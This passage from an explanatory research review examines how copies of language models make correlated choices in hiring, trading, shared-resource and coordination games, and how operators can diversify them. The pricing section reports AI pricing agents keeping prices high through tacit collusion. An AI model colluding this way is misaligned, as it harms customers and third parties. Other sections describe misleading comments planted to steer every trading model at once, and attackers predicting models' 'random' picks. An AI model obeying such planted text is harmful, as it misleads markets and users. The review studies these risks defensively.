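| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The actual rate was at least about three times the independent rate on all 11 datasets. When a system improved, it was less likely to fix its errors on cases that both other systems also got wrong. These cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only 10% of those it did fix.

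People also fail on the same cases as each other. Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists at diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, and the dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did. So overlap above chance doesn't show that models are more alike than the people they replace. However, the models' results overlapped more on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' did not.

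The best evidence from hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company's algorithms did not recommend 41.8% of the applications, which employers were then unlikely to consider.

Among people who applied to four positions, the algorithms rejected 10% from all four. If every application had carried the average risk of rejection, independent decisions would have rejected about 3% from all four. Among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms rejected 4% from all ten, compared with about 0.02% by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to ten, so 4% is about 21 people. But Bommasani and colleagues also calculated the expected rate of rejection from every position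 using each position's own rejection rate, and the actual rate was higher for every number of applications.

Some employers used the same model, though few people applied to more than one of them. The company also kept applicants' game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so a bad performance could hurt someone's applications to several employers even if the employers used different models.

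For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications with invented résumés to 108 large US companies. Rejections by several companies were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently. But the experimenters had designed the résumés to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. If some applicants are weaker, even employers who decide separately will tend to reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so we can't tell how many of the extra rejections were errors.

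They also had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But real applicants can't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their past applications through other applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

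These models were not language models. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) is the broadest test of language models on decisions of this kind. It gave 50 models six prediction tasks, each with four variations of the prompt. The models made similar predictions, but people rarely got a bad result with no alternative. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat. This suggests that employers who write their own prompts will not make all the same errors, even if they use the same model.

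Gorecki and Hardt's result is compatible with the résumé ratings from Kim and colleagues, because errors can be clearly correlated and still leave most people with at least one system that judges them correctly. The number of people whom every system misjudges depends on the error rates and on how many employers a person can try. The pymetrics study followed the same applicants across employers, but no study of language models in use seems to have done so.

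Switching among equally accurate models may do less than hoped to change who is selected. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, found several reasons for this, including biases that make all of these models rate some qualified people as risky.

### What naming games can say about selection

An agreement rate from a picking task can't replace any of these measurements. It measures how often models choose the same option among equally good ones, as when two models both say "Tokyo", and not how often two screeners make the same mistake, such as rejecting a good applicant.

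An agreement rate can mislead even when it is measured on real applications, because accurate screeners agree whenever they are both right. Two independent screeners that each accept 95% of good applicants will agree about them 90.5% of the time. A more useful measure is how often the second screener rejects good applicants whom the first has rejected. This rate equals the second screener's usual error rate on good applicants (5% here) if the two screeners' errors are independent, and 100% if they are identical.

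Naming games are more relevant when applicants are nearly tied. If fifty people are equally qualified for one interview, choosing among them resembles a picking task, and copies of a model might keep choosing the same person for some trivial reason. Some philosophers would object to this even if the firm loses nothing. Hedden and Raghavan discuss John Broome's view that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it. No one has yet tested whether models' habits in choosing flowers and cities carry over to ties between applicants.

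The divergence game has a closer parallel in hiring, because firms have reasons to avoid picking the same applicants. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) study firms that can each hold a limited number of interviews and all see the same score for each applicant, which is the chance that the applicant passes an interview. An applicant who receives several offers accepts one at random.

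Suppose two firms can each interview one person. The top applicant has an 80% chance of passing and the next has 60%. If both firms interview the top applicant, and both interviews always have the same result, each firm has a 40% chance of hiring someone. A firm that switches to the other applicant raises its chance to 60% and its competitor's to 80%. The expected number of hires rises from 0.8 to 1.4.

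The argument that sharing doesn't change the number of people without jobs relies on Peng and Garg's assumption that firms fill every position. Firms that all chase the same applicants may leave some positions empty, and in the model of Baek and colleagues the resulting loss can be large. When many firms have very few interviews each, firms that take their competitors into account make many times as many hires as firms that all start at the top of the list. They also do almost as well as if a central planner had assigned the interviews.

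To respond in this way, a firm has to know how many others are interviewing each applicant. Baek and colleagues show that a firm can't easily learn this from its own hiring record, because even a simple choice between two groups of applicants could take hundreds of observations. They conclude that the platform supplying the scores would have to tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

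Firms that leave such choices to language models could also end up choosing the same applicants, since copies of a model often chose the same option in the divergence game of Ballestero and colleagues. The rate in that game probably doesn't carry over directly to hiring, where the options are unequal and each firm has its own name, location and job description. These differences between firms could help models avoid each other's choices, as labelling the players did in the study by Yuan and colleagues, but only if the models use them to choose different applicants.

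## Judging the risk in markets and shared resources

An investor who sells a share pushes its price down a little. A thousand investors who sell in the same hour can cause a crash that none could cause alone. Power grids and computer networks have a similar weakness, because they can serve any of their users but not all of them at once. In all three, a choice that is harmless when one language model makes it can do damage when many make it together.

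### How a shared model leads to one-sided trading

Some of what traders do corrects mispricing, as when they buy a share that costs less than it is worth. The rest of their trading has other causes, such as a reaction to the tone of a headline. If these other reactions are independent, they mostly cancel out across a large group. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show what happens when they are correlated. With *N* traders, the variance of the average reaction is

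σ² × (1 − ρ) / *N* + σ² × ρ

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's reaction and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' reactions. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second stays the same.

To estimate the second term, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each order that responded to mispricing. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and at least 0.010 for a group of any size. A very large group of these models therefore varies about as much as two independent traders. The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so one or two unusual models could strongly influence the trend.

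Correlated trading can also make prices more accurate. In a simulated market where the traders saw an asset's true value, prices followed that value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then showed every model the same eight comments, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower estimate. In markets made up entirely of models, the average pricing error increased to between five and seven times the baseline. No people traded in these markets, so we don't know whether people would have resisted the false comments better.

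Different models can also react to the same news in opposite ways. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (Li and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) simulated markets with 15 traders who read that a company was issuing new shares. After the announcement, groups made up entirely of Mistral 7B copies bought and never sold, while groups made up entirely of Qwen 2.5 7B copies sold and never bought. With five copies each of Mistral, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B, trading was completely one-sided in just 4 of 30 runs.

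A mixed group of models can still become unbalanced, because a model affects the price only when it trades. In a second event, about layoffs, adding an explanation to the announcement led Mistral to trade at 75% of its opportunities, up from 14%. Mistral then placed 57% of the orders, although it made up a third of the traders. Across the 30 runs, the market went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders. For the share issue, changing the wording also changed which models traded, but the effects cancelled out and the balance between buy and sell orders hardly changed. All three models are small and old, so these results are better evidence that wording can matter than of how today's trading systems behave.

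Shared selling rules may be more dangerous than shared opinions. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated AI advisers that manage money for many clients. When most clients used one provider, the advisers' views were about as varied as those of two independent investors. Spreading clients evenly across providers would have raised that number only to 3.5. But these views mostly led advisers to move money between stocks. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules, such as halving a client's investments after a 15% loss.

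In Kohli's simulation, spreading clients over more providers changed the size of the worst sell-offs by 0.2%. Varying the rules, spreading trades over several days and limiting the advisers' share of trading together cut the size of these sell-offs by 63%. Kohli represented the advisers' views with random numbers instead of asking real models, so we can't use the results to estimate how often models would turn against the whole market at once.

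### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Chatbot outages provide evidence from real markets because many investors lose access at the same moment. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examines 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares trading in 2,340 US stocks during each outage with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

| Measure | Change during outages |
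|---|---|
| Trading volume of individual investors | −5.6% |
| Price impact of trades | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one firm | −12.1% |
| Volatility across the whole market | −27.5% |

Stocks also moved together less during ChatGPT outages, when the strongest common pattern explained 11.4% of the market's price movements, compared with 17.0% at other times. The study concludes that ChatGPT gives investors similar views, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. When ChatGPT was available, prices tended to fall briefly and then recover after heavy selling by individuals, which suggests that these investors had overreacted.

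The most direct measure of one-sided trading, the size of the gap between individual investors' purchases and sales, does not support this conclusion because it did not change significantly during outages. The gap fluctuated less when ChatGPT was available, which He takes as a sign of similar decisions, but a larger number of independent traders would also produce a steadier gap. The study also had no data on which investors used ChatGPT or what answers they received.

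An earlier study found similar effects but interpreted them differently. According to its abstract, which appears in *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, trading volume, price impact and volatility all fell during ChatGPT outages. The study attributes these changes to a loss of informed trading and finds that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. ChatGPT may well give investors useful information while leading them to some of the same mistakes.

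*AIDA* (2026) matched a registry of 5,868 AI outages with cryptocurrency trades on two blockchain networks, Ethereum and Base. The outages had no clear effect on trading programs that were already running, but during OpenAI outages, one measure of new trading programs launched on Base was 24% lower. This suggests that the programs' operators use language models mainly to write code. If models give many operators similar code, their programs could keep acting alike even while the models are offline, but the study did not measure how similar the programs were.

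### Herding and thinking alike

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and follow others. Models can make the same trade without herding, because they reach the same conclusion from the same news. Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested for herding by giving four models from 2024 and 2025 an experiment previously run on finance professionals.

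The traders act one after another. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and each trader gets a private signal of its value that is correct 70% of the time. In one version, the price always reflects the earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own signals. In the other, the asset may also keep its starting value of 50. The market maker, who sets the price, doesn't know whether the value has changed and adjusts the price too slowly, so copying earlier trades can be profitable.

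| Decisions | Finance professionals | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal, herding never pays | 45.7% | 61.0% |
| Herded, herding never pays | 4.9% | 0% |
| Followed own signal, herding can pay | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Herded, herding can pay | 6.2% | 0% |

The models herded less than people, even when herding would have been profitable. In one case, the price was 62 and most earlier traders had bought. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, using only the signal's accuracy. If it had also accounted for the earlier trades, the values would have been 96 and 83, so the best decision was to buy after either signal. When Hansen and Lee prompted the models to make optimal decisions, the models herded in 47% of cases.

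These results reduce the concern about bubbles that grow because traders copy each other. They are weaker evidence about models that read the same news, because each trader in the experiment had a separate signal. Two such signals agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two traders who received and followed the same signal would always make the same trade, even if neither copied the other.

The models also made mistakes that copies of the same model might share. They responded correctly to both signals in 98.5% of cases when green meant good news and red meant bad news, but in only 50.8% when the colours were swapped. In a quarter of the cases with swapped colours, they bought on bad news and sold on good news.

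Other simulations suggest that bubbles depend heavily on how people set up the traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prompts that strengthened or weakened particular biases changed the size of price bubbles. *Machine Spirits* (2026) concludes that it is hard to predict whether a market with language models will form a bubble.

### A coordination game that can end in a run

A run on an investment fund is an especially bad outcome of a coordination game in which each investor does best by staying if the others stay and leaving if they leave. Suppose ten investors each have $1 in a fund, and the fund has to sell $1.20 of assets for every dollar it pays out early. If nobody withdraws, each share will grow to $1.20. But if seven investors withdraw, the fund has to sell $8.40 of assets. The remaining $1.60 will grow by 20% to $1.92, leaving the other three investors with 64 cents each.

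In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had two kinds of AI investor play a game like this. One kind used language models, and the other used Q-learning, a method that learns from the rewards of repeated trials. Both stayed in the fund when its prospects were good and left when they were bad. In between, where either choice could be best, the Q-learning investors settled on a sharp rule for when to leave. The language models formed different beliefs about what other investors would do, so some left and some stayed.

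The language models had identical prompts, but nothing in the game gave them a focal point, and they disagreed about whether to withdraw. This disagreement makes it less likely that they will all withdraw at once, but also makes the number of withdrawals harder to predict. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate signal about the fund's prospects, the models coordinated much better and behaved largely as economic theory predicts.

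Q-learning investors were more prone to runs. When the fund could default, they often left even when its prospects justified staying. Anand and colleagues attribute this to early losses, after which the algorithm rarely tried staying again. Yang (2024) similarly found in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* that Q-learning traders may coordinate on a currency attack more effectively than people do. These Q-learning findings should not be applied to language models, which behaved quite differently in the fund experiment.

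### Competing for limited capacity

Sharing a resource can resemble the divergence game, since some users have to hold back while others go ahead. The El Farol problem illustrates this with a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language models repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a shared resource. The models could see the number of requests in recent rounds but could not communicate.

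With four players and capacity for two, the system overloads when three or more make a request:

| Players | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Each requests at random half the time | 31.25% |
| Smaller models | 53.8% |
| Larger models | 72.5% |

The random rule is a demanding comparison because it serves the system's safety, whereas the models were told to maximise their own rewards. A player earned a point for requesting when there was no overload or staying out when there was one, and otherwise lost a point. Requesting therefore wins if at most one of the other three players requests, and staying out wins only if all three do. Independent, self-interested players would each request about 65% of the time, the rate at which both choices are equally likely to win, and would overload the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than this, and the larger models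 did worse.

Overloads can also occur when models choose independently. Four independent players who each requested 74% of the time would produce the larger models' overload rate. In runs with three models and capacity for one, all three received the same personality prompt. Overload ranged from 25% with a cautious personality to 89% with an optimistic one, but the models' requests were only weakly correlated from round to round. Most of the overload in these runs came from models requesting too often.

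The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain because the runs differed in personality prompts and in how the experimenters added randomness. Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile. Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 players from the four-player experiments with larger models in a group that contributed to overloads in an average of 21% of rounds. Every overload involves at least three of the four players, so a 72.5% overload rate would mean that the average player contributed in at least 54% of rounds. These figures could not both be right for the same runs, even if the other 23 members of the group never contributed to an overload.

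No people took part in the experiment. Mori and Johnson mention an earlier study of 20 language models that could communicate, in which attendance at the bar stayed only slightly above capacity.

Crowding is less likely if models prefer different targets. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 US airports. Llama models of different sizes named the same five favourites in fewer than 13% of cases. This test is strict because two lists that share four airports count as different. But repeated answers from one model quickly settled on the same favourites. Travel assistants built on one model could therefore send many people to the same place, even if assistants built on different models would spread them out.

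### Predictable choices as a security weakness

Anyone who can run the same model can find out in advance what it is likely to choose. In the random-number test by Jang and colleagues, an attacker who guessed GPT-4o's most common answer, 42, would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 1% for a truly random number from 1 to 100. The test didn't measure how easy it is to guess a longer secret, such as a password. Software that needs a secret can avoid the problem by using a random number generator.

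Attackers can also exploit predictable reactions. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, misleading comments affected every trader at once, so a single false story could move the whole market. Concentration among AI providers increases this risk even if it doesn't cause crashes by itself. In Kohli's simulation, an attack on one provider did about 5.7 times as much damage at current levels of concentration as in a diversified market.

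### Similarity as a reason to cooperate

Similarity can also help players avoid a bad outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

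Two copies that always choose the same thing can only get 2 points or 1 point each, which seems to be a reason to cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a good reason. It is under evidential decision theory, because a player's choice is evidence about what the copy will choose, but not under causal decision theory, because the player's choice does not cause the copy to do anything.

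Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With it, they responded in very different ways:

| Model | Response as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | always defects |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cooperates 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at higher levels |
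| GPT-4o | mixes both choices at every level |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B | always defect at 0%, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% |

The models' written reasoning helps explain where they switch. Many treated the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice. If the partner otherwise always defects, then with the payoffs above, cooperating earns an average of 2*b* points at similarity *b* and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better above 50%. A few models instead assumed that the partner would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting then earns an average of 3 − 2*b*, so cooperating is better only above 75%.

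The models reasoned mostly about their own reward and rarely about the total for both players. Gemini and Claude also accepted some poor evidence of similarity, cooperating even when the score supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. A false score could therefore lead a model to cooperate with a partner that intends to defect.

A genuine similarity score can also mislead. When Kundu and colleagues measured similarity from the models' answers to moral questions, the scores were high and most games ended in cooperation. But two models can answer moral questions alike and still play differently. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the score, so a partner that cooperated because of a high score would earn nothing. Even playing alike doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because two models that both defect each earn less than if both had cooperated.

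### When the players are sellers

Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them $6 a unit. There are 100 customers who buy one each from the cheaper shop, or split evenly between the shops if the prices are equal. Each shop earns $200 if both charge $10, and $150 if both charge $9. If one charges $9 and the other charges $10, the cheaper shop earns $300 and the other earns nothing.

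This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means charging $10. If both shops charge $10, they earn $100 more in total than if both charged $9, and their customers pay $100 more. When sellers keep prices high like this without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

AI systems can already learn to keep prices high through repeated play. Anand and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Q-learning programs reliably learned to price above the competitive level, and a 2024 study that found the same tendency in pricing agents based on language models. Sellers who compete repeatedly can respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, which makes undercutting less attractive. If similar models cooperate because they expect each other to make the same choice, they might keep prices high from the first round, before any seller has punished a price cut.

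Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents could collude against users or third parties, but they did not test models that set prices. They found that cooperation based on similarity became much harder with more than two players, so collusion may be more likely in a market with two sellers than in one with many.

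## Making systems choose differently when it matters

Many of the harms in hiring, markets and shared resources come from models making the same choice at the same time. Operators can reduce this without retraining a model, sometimes just by changing a setting or a few words in the prompt. But most of these measures also make models worse at matching each other's choices when a task requires it.

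### Raising the temperature

The quickest change to try is raising the temperature. Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment with ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. At the lowest setting, two runs of a model agreed significantly more often in all three versions of the experiment, which helps in the coordination game but hurts in the divergence game. The highest setting reduced agreement in all three, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Even at these extremes, models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing. The test also excluded models whose output became unintelligible at extreme temperatures, which is another drawback of this approach.

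Raising the temperature is a poor substitute for choosing at random. In the task by Yuan and colleagues, two copies of a model had ten rounds to collect eight targets, and they got nothing in a round when they chose the same target. Copies with identical descriptions completed the task in 0.7% of episodes at temperature 0, 12.7% at 0.7 and 11.3% at 1.

Two players choosing uniformly at random among the remaining targets would do far better. Their chance of choosing differently would be 7/8 with eight targets left, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. They would finish in the minimum of four rounds only 27% of the time, but ten rounds allow six collisions, so they would complete about 98% of episodes. Raising the temperature adds some randomness, but the same targets remain the model's most likely choices.

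### Changing the prompt

Another easy option is to ask for something less obvious. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. One included an instruction to be a poet who avoids clichés, and another included an instruction to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five rewordings made the answers more varied as measured by embeddings, but had a smaller effect on the ideas in them. When another language model sorted the answers by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest rewordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures exclude answers that the sorting model couldn't classify, which rose from 20% of all answers to between 39% and 45%. The study also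 didn't establish whether the new metaphors were as good as the old ones.

Rewording the prompt in the same way for every copy may move them all to the same new choice, as happened with the letter Q in the divergence game. It can be better to give each copy a different prompt. Jang and colleagues did this when they had GPT-4o answer opinion surveys as 100 different personas. For each call, software randomly chose one of four orders for the options, one of three phrasings and one of three places for the persona description, for 36 possible combinations. The average distance between the model's answers and those of real respondents fell from 0.46 to 0.36, without any extra calls.

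On a subset of 20 questions, varying the prompts reduced the distance by 0.112, while raising the temperature to 1.5 reduced it by only 0.015. Superficial changes to the spacing, punctuation and opening words did not reduce it at all. On open-ended questions, which have no options to reorder, paraphrasing alone increased variety about as much as multiplying the number of equally likely answers by 2.7 would.

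Changing the order of the options can greatly help copies of a model choose differently, but it can also ruin their ability to choose the same option. Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the list of targets in reverse and told both copies that their orders might differ. With instructions to take the most useful action, the copies' success at choosing different targets rose from 41% to 95%. When both had to choose the same target, their success fell from 97% to zero. Each copy probably favoured the top of its own list.

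### Giving copies different personas

Personas are a more elaborate way to vary the prompt. Ballestero and colleagues drew 50 people from their human sample and gave 14 models descriptions of them, including their age, gender, ethnicity, occupation and education. Each model answered every question once as each person, in all three versions of the experiment.

The personas moved the models' agreement rates closer to people's, but the models still did much worse than people when they had to differ. When the researchers averaged over all pairs, including pairs of different models, personas did not improve results in the divergence game and worsened them in the coordination game. A teacher and a nurse might prefer different flowers, but neither persona helps a model decide which unusual flower to choose when it is trying to avoid a stranger's choice.

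A persona also doesn't make the model's choice random. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same survey question 50 times with the same persona, it gave the same answer every time for 57% of the question and persona combinations they tested. Two copies with the same persona will therefore often match, so an operator with thousands of copies would need many personas that lead to different choices.

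### Listing answers and drawing one

If any valid answer will do, a more direct method is to make a list and draw from it. Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list 100 valid answers to each question, or all the valid answers when the question was about letters or months. In a second prompt, they showed each model its list and asked it to select one entry uniformly at random. Most models could list far more answers than they normally used, so a lack of alternatives doesn't explain their collisions.

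| How the two players choose | Agreement, same model | Agreement, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Both try to differ, as in the original game | 27% | 9% |
| Both list answers and select one | 12% | 4% |
| One tries to differ, the other lists and selects | 4% | 3% |

Agreement between copies was lowest when one used the list and the other tried to be obscure. The models did not choose evenly from their lists, so two copies using this method still shared some biases. Mixing the two methods combines different biases, which makes the copies less likely to make the same choice.

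Having ordinary software draw the entry at random would remove the bias in the selection. If the lists held 100 answers for ten of the questions, 26 for the letter question and 12 for the month question, two players drawing uniformly from identical lists would match about 2% of the time on average. That is better than people's 3.5% in the divergence game. No one seems to have run this experiment, but the estimate assumes only that the lists are about as long as the researchers requested and that the software draws evenly.

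Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed, adds probabilities to the list. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities and then drawing one joke according to those numbers. Here is how it could work for a city, with invented probabilities:

| City | Stated probability | Random numbers that select it |
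|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 40% | 0 to 0.40 |
| Paris | 30% | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Lima | 15% | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Nairobi | 10% | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Oslo | 5% | 0.95 to 1 |

If the software draws 0.78, the answer is Lima. Two copies that write this list and draw separately will match 28.5% of the time, even though both might have answered Tokyo if asked directly.

The random number has to come from outside the model. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for random numbers between 0 and 1, its answers clustered around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.11. In this example, numbers like these would usually lead to Paris. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists a related method, String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings to vary the answers. Generating those strings with software is also safer.

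The stated probabilities may not be worth asking for if all the answers are equally acceptable. Drawing evenly from the same five cities would reduce the match rate from 28.5% to 20%, and a longer list would reduce it further. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On one set of simple questions, GPT-4o's coverage score for lists of up to 100 answers was 93% with a plain request and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, the scores were 92% and 89%.

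Probabilities are more useful when the draw should reflect how common the answers are, as in a simulated survey. But they don't measure quality. A random draw from 100 restaurants may send someone to the worst one, so an operator should remove unsuitable answers before drawing.

Independent draws also become less reliable as the number of players grows. Ten copies drawing from the same 100 answers will all choose different ones only 63% of the time. If the operator can give each copy a different number from 1 to 10, the copies can use those numbers to always pick different entries from a shared list.

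### Turning roles into a division of work

A number or role helps only if the copies have a way to act on it. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the labels Leader and Follower did not help on their own at temperature 0, because both copies still favoured the same target and changed their choices in the same way after a collision.

Yuan and colleagues' solution, Theory of Scene, is a set of instructions for turning the labels into a division of work. Before choosing, each copy works through three steps:

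1. It checks whether the roles already divide the work or whether the players are competing for the same targets.
2. It works out whether each target needs one player, all the players together or several players in sequence.
3. It derives a plan for the whole team and does the part that belongs to its role.

Suppose the targets are eight coloured balls that the copies must take separately. Both could sort the colours alphabetically, with Leader taking the first four and Follower the last four. If each ball instead needs both copies, they can go through the same list together. Both can work out the whole plan, so neither needs to predict the other's next choice.

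The table compares three sets of instructions at temperature 0.7. All copies had the Leader and Follower labels. In the mixed task, some targets needed one player and others needed both.

| Instructions | Must differ | Must match | Mixed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% |
| Predict the other copy and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% | 71.1% |
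| Divide the work by role | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The labels and the instructions are both necessary. Without different labels, the same instructions worked in only 12.7% of the episodes where the copies had to differ. The second step matters most for the mixed task, where removing it cut success from 99.3% to 18.0%.

If the copies only had to choose different targets, software that drew targets at random would be nearly as successful as dividing the work by role, at about 98% by the calculation above. But it would waste about 30% of rounds, compared with 15% for the role method. Random draws would also rarely work when both copies had to choose the same target, so the role method has the greatest advantage in tasks that require both differing and matching.

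With this method, copies that saw the targets in different orders still completed over 90% of the episodes in which they had to match and over 80% of the mixed ones. When the copies saw the targets in the same order, three other open models did almost as well as the original one, averaging between 98% and 100%. The tests did not include the largest commercial models.

Dividing a resource is harder because one mistake can be permanent. In another test, five copies of the same model harvested from a shared resource that regrew each round but collapsed if they took too much. When the copies were told to predict each other, the resource lasted an average of 32% of the 12 rounds. Dividing the work by role raised this to 85%. In a longer version, some games still failed after a single round in which the copies divided up the whole resource instead of the half they could safely take. Software that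 enforces a fixed limit on each copy's harvest would be safer.

### Using different models

Some similarity comes from the model itself, so giving each copy a different label can't remove it. For example, copies that misjudge the same résumé will reject the same applicant no matter how the operator numbers them. Using models with different tendencies is a more natural remedy here, though testing and maintaining several models costs more.

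In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, pairing different models instead of copies of the same model cut agreement from 27% to 9% when the aim was to differ, but also from 72% to 53% when the aim was to match. These figures are averages, and models from different companies can also favour the same answers and make the same mistakes. An operator should therefore measure the models it plans to combine.

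Replacing one copy of a model with a different model can help when the systems must choose differently, but it can also hurt when they must match. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, copies told to take the most useful action succeeded 41% of the time when they had to differ. Replacing one copy with Gemma-4-26B raised this to 53%, and replacing it with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B raised it to 51%. But Qwen also lowered success at matching from 97% to 78%, while Gemma did not lower it.

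### Training for variety

Developers can also change the probabilities themselves, but this requires data, computing power and access to the model's weights. Skobelev and colleagues took the four small models from their survey comparison and fine-tuned them on people's real answers.

With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median ratio of a model's agreement rate to people's stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 for every model on every survey. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human rate. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that rate, but after a little training on a US survey, its agreement rate was 2.2 times that of people. More data brought it back towards the human rate.

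The same training can also reduce variety when there is too much. On the programming problems, the two Qwen models had varied more than people and the two Gemma models had varied less. Training on accepted human solutions moved all four closer to the human level.

Systems that must avoid each other's choices need more variety than people ordinarily show. Two people in the picking task named the same flower about 28% of the time, so copies of a model that perfectly reproduced people's mix of answers would collide just as often. People collided less only when they had a reason to differ. A developer who wants models to do the same would need to train them on tasks that reward differing, or give them a way to use roles or outside random numbers.

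Jang and colleagues suggest rewarding answers as a group, because rewarding each answer separately favours repeating the best one. They also suggest training models to follow a requested distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B. They did not test either idea.

Other researchers have built control over variety into training. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that shows a model several kinds of correct answer and lets the user control how it samples from them. On maths and coding tasks, the method preserved variety during reinforcement learning, while a model that started from ordinary training on worked examples lost it. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses reinforcement learning with mode tokens, markers that specify which kind of answer the model should give. Giving copies of a model different markers could work much like giving them roles, but only if the markers made their choices differ in the way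 the task requires.

### Choosing a measure and checking it

Suppose a company has 20 copies of a research assistant, and each must choose one of 100 papers to review. The company could proceed as follows:

1. **Decide whether the task rewards matching or differing.** Two reviews of the same paper waste effort, so the copies should choose different papers. They should still use the same format for their reviews. If the company wanted a second opinion on each paper, it would want some overlap in the papers and independent mistakes in the reviews.

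2. **Measure agreement on the real task.** The company should run the actual prompt many times in separate calls, with the papers listed as they will be in use. If two copies choose the same paper 27% of the time, about 51 of the 190 possible pairs will collide. Perfectly random choices would reduce this to about two pairs. A test with flowers or cities can't replace this measurement, because agreement varies so much between questions.

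3. **Choose the simplest measure that fits.** The company controls all 20 copies, so it can number them and have ordinary software assign the papers, with no collisions at all. If the copies belonged to different customers and couldn't share a numbering system, each could draw a paper using an outside random number generator. If the problem were shared mistakes in the reviews, the company could try different models. For the format, it should do the opposite and give every copy the same fixed rule.

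4. **Test again for what the change might have spoiled.** The company should check that the copies now choose different papers, that the reviews are as accurate as before and that the formats still match. If some papers need a specialist model, random assignment could reduce collisions and still produce worse reviews. The company should also repeat the test when it changes the model or the prompt, since either can give the copies a new favourite.
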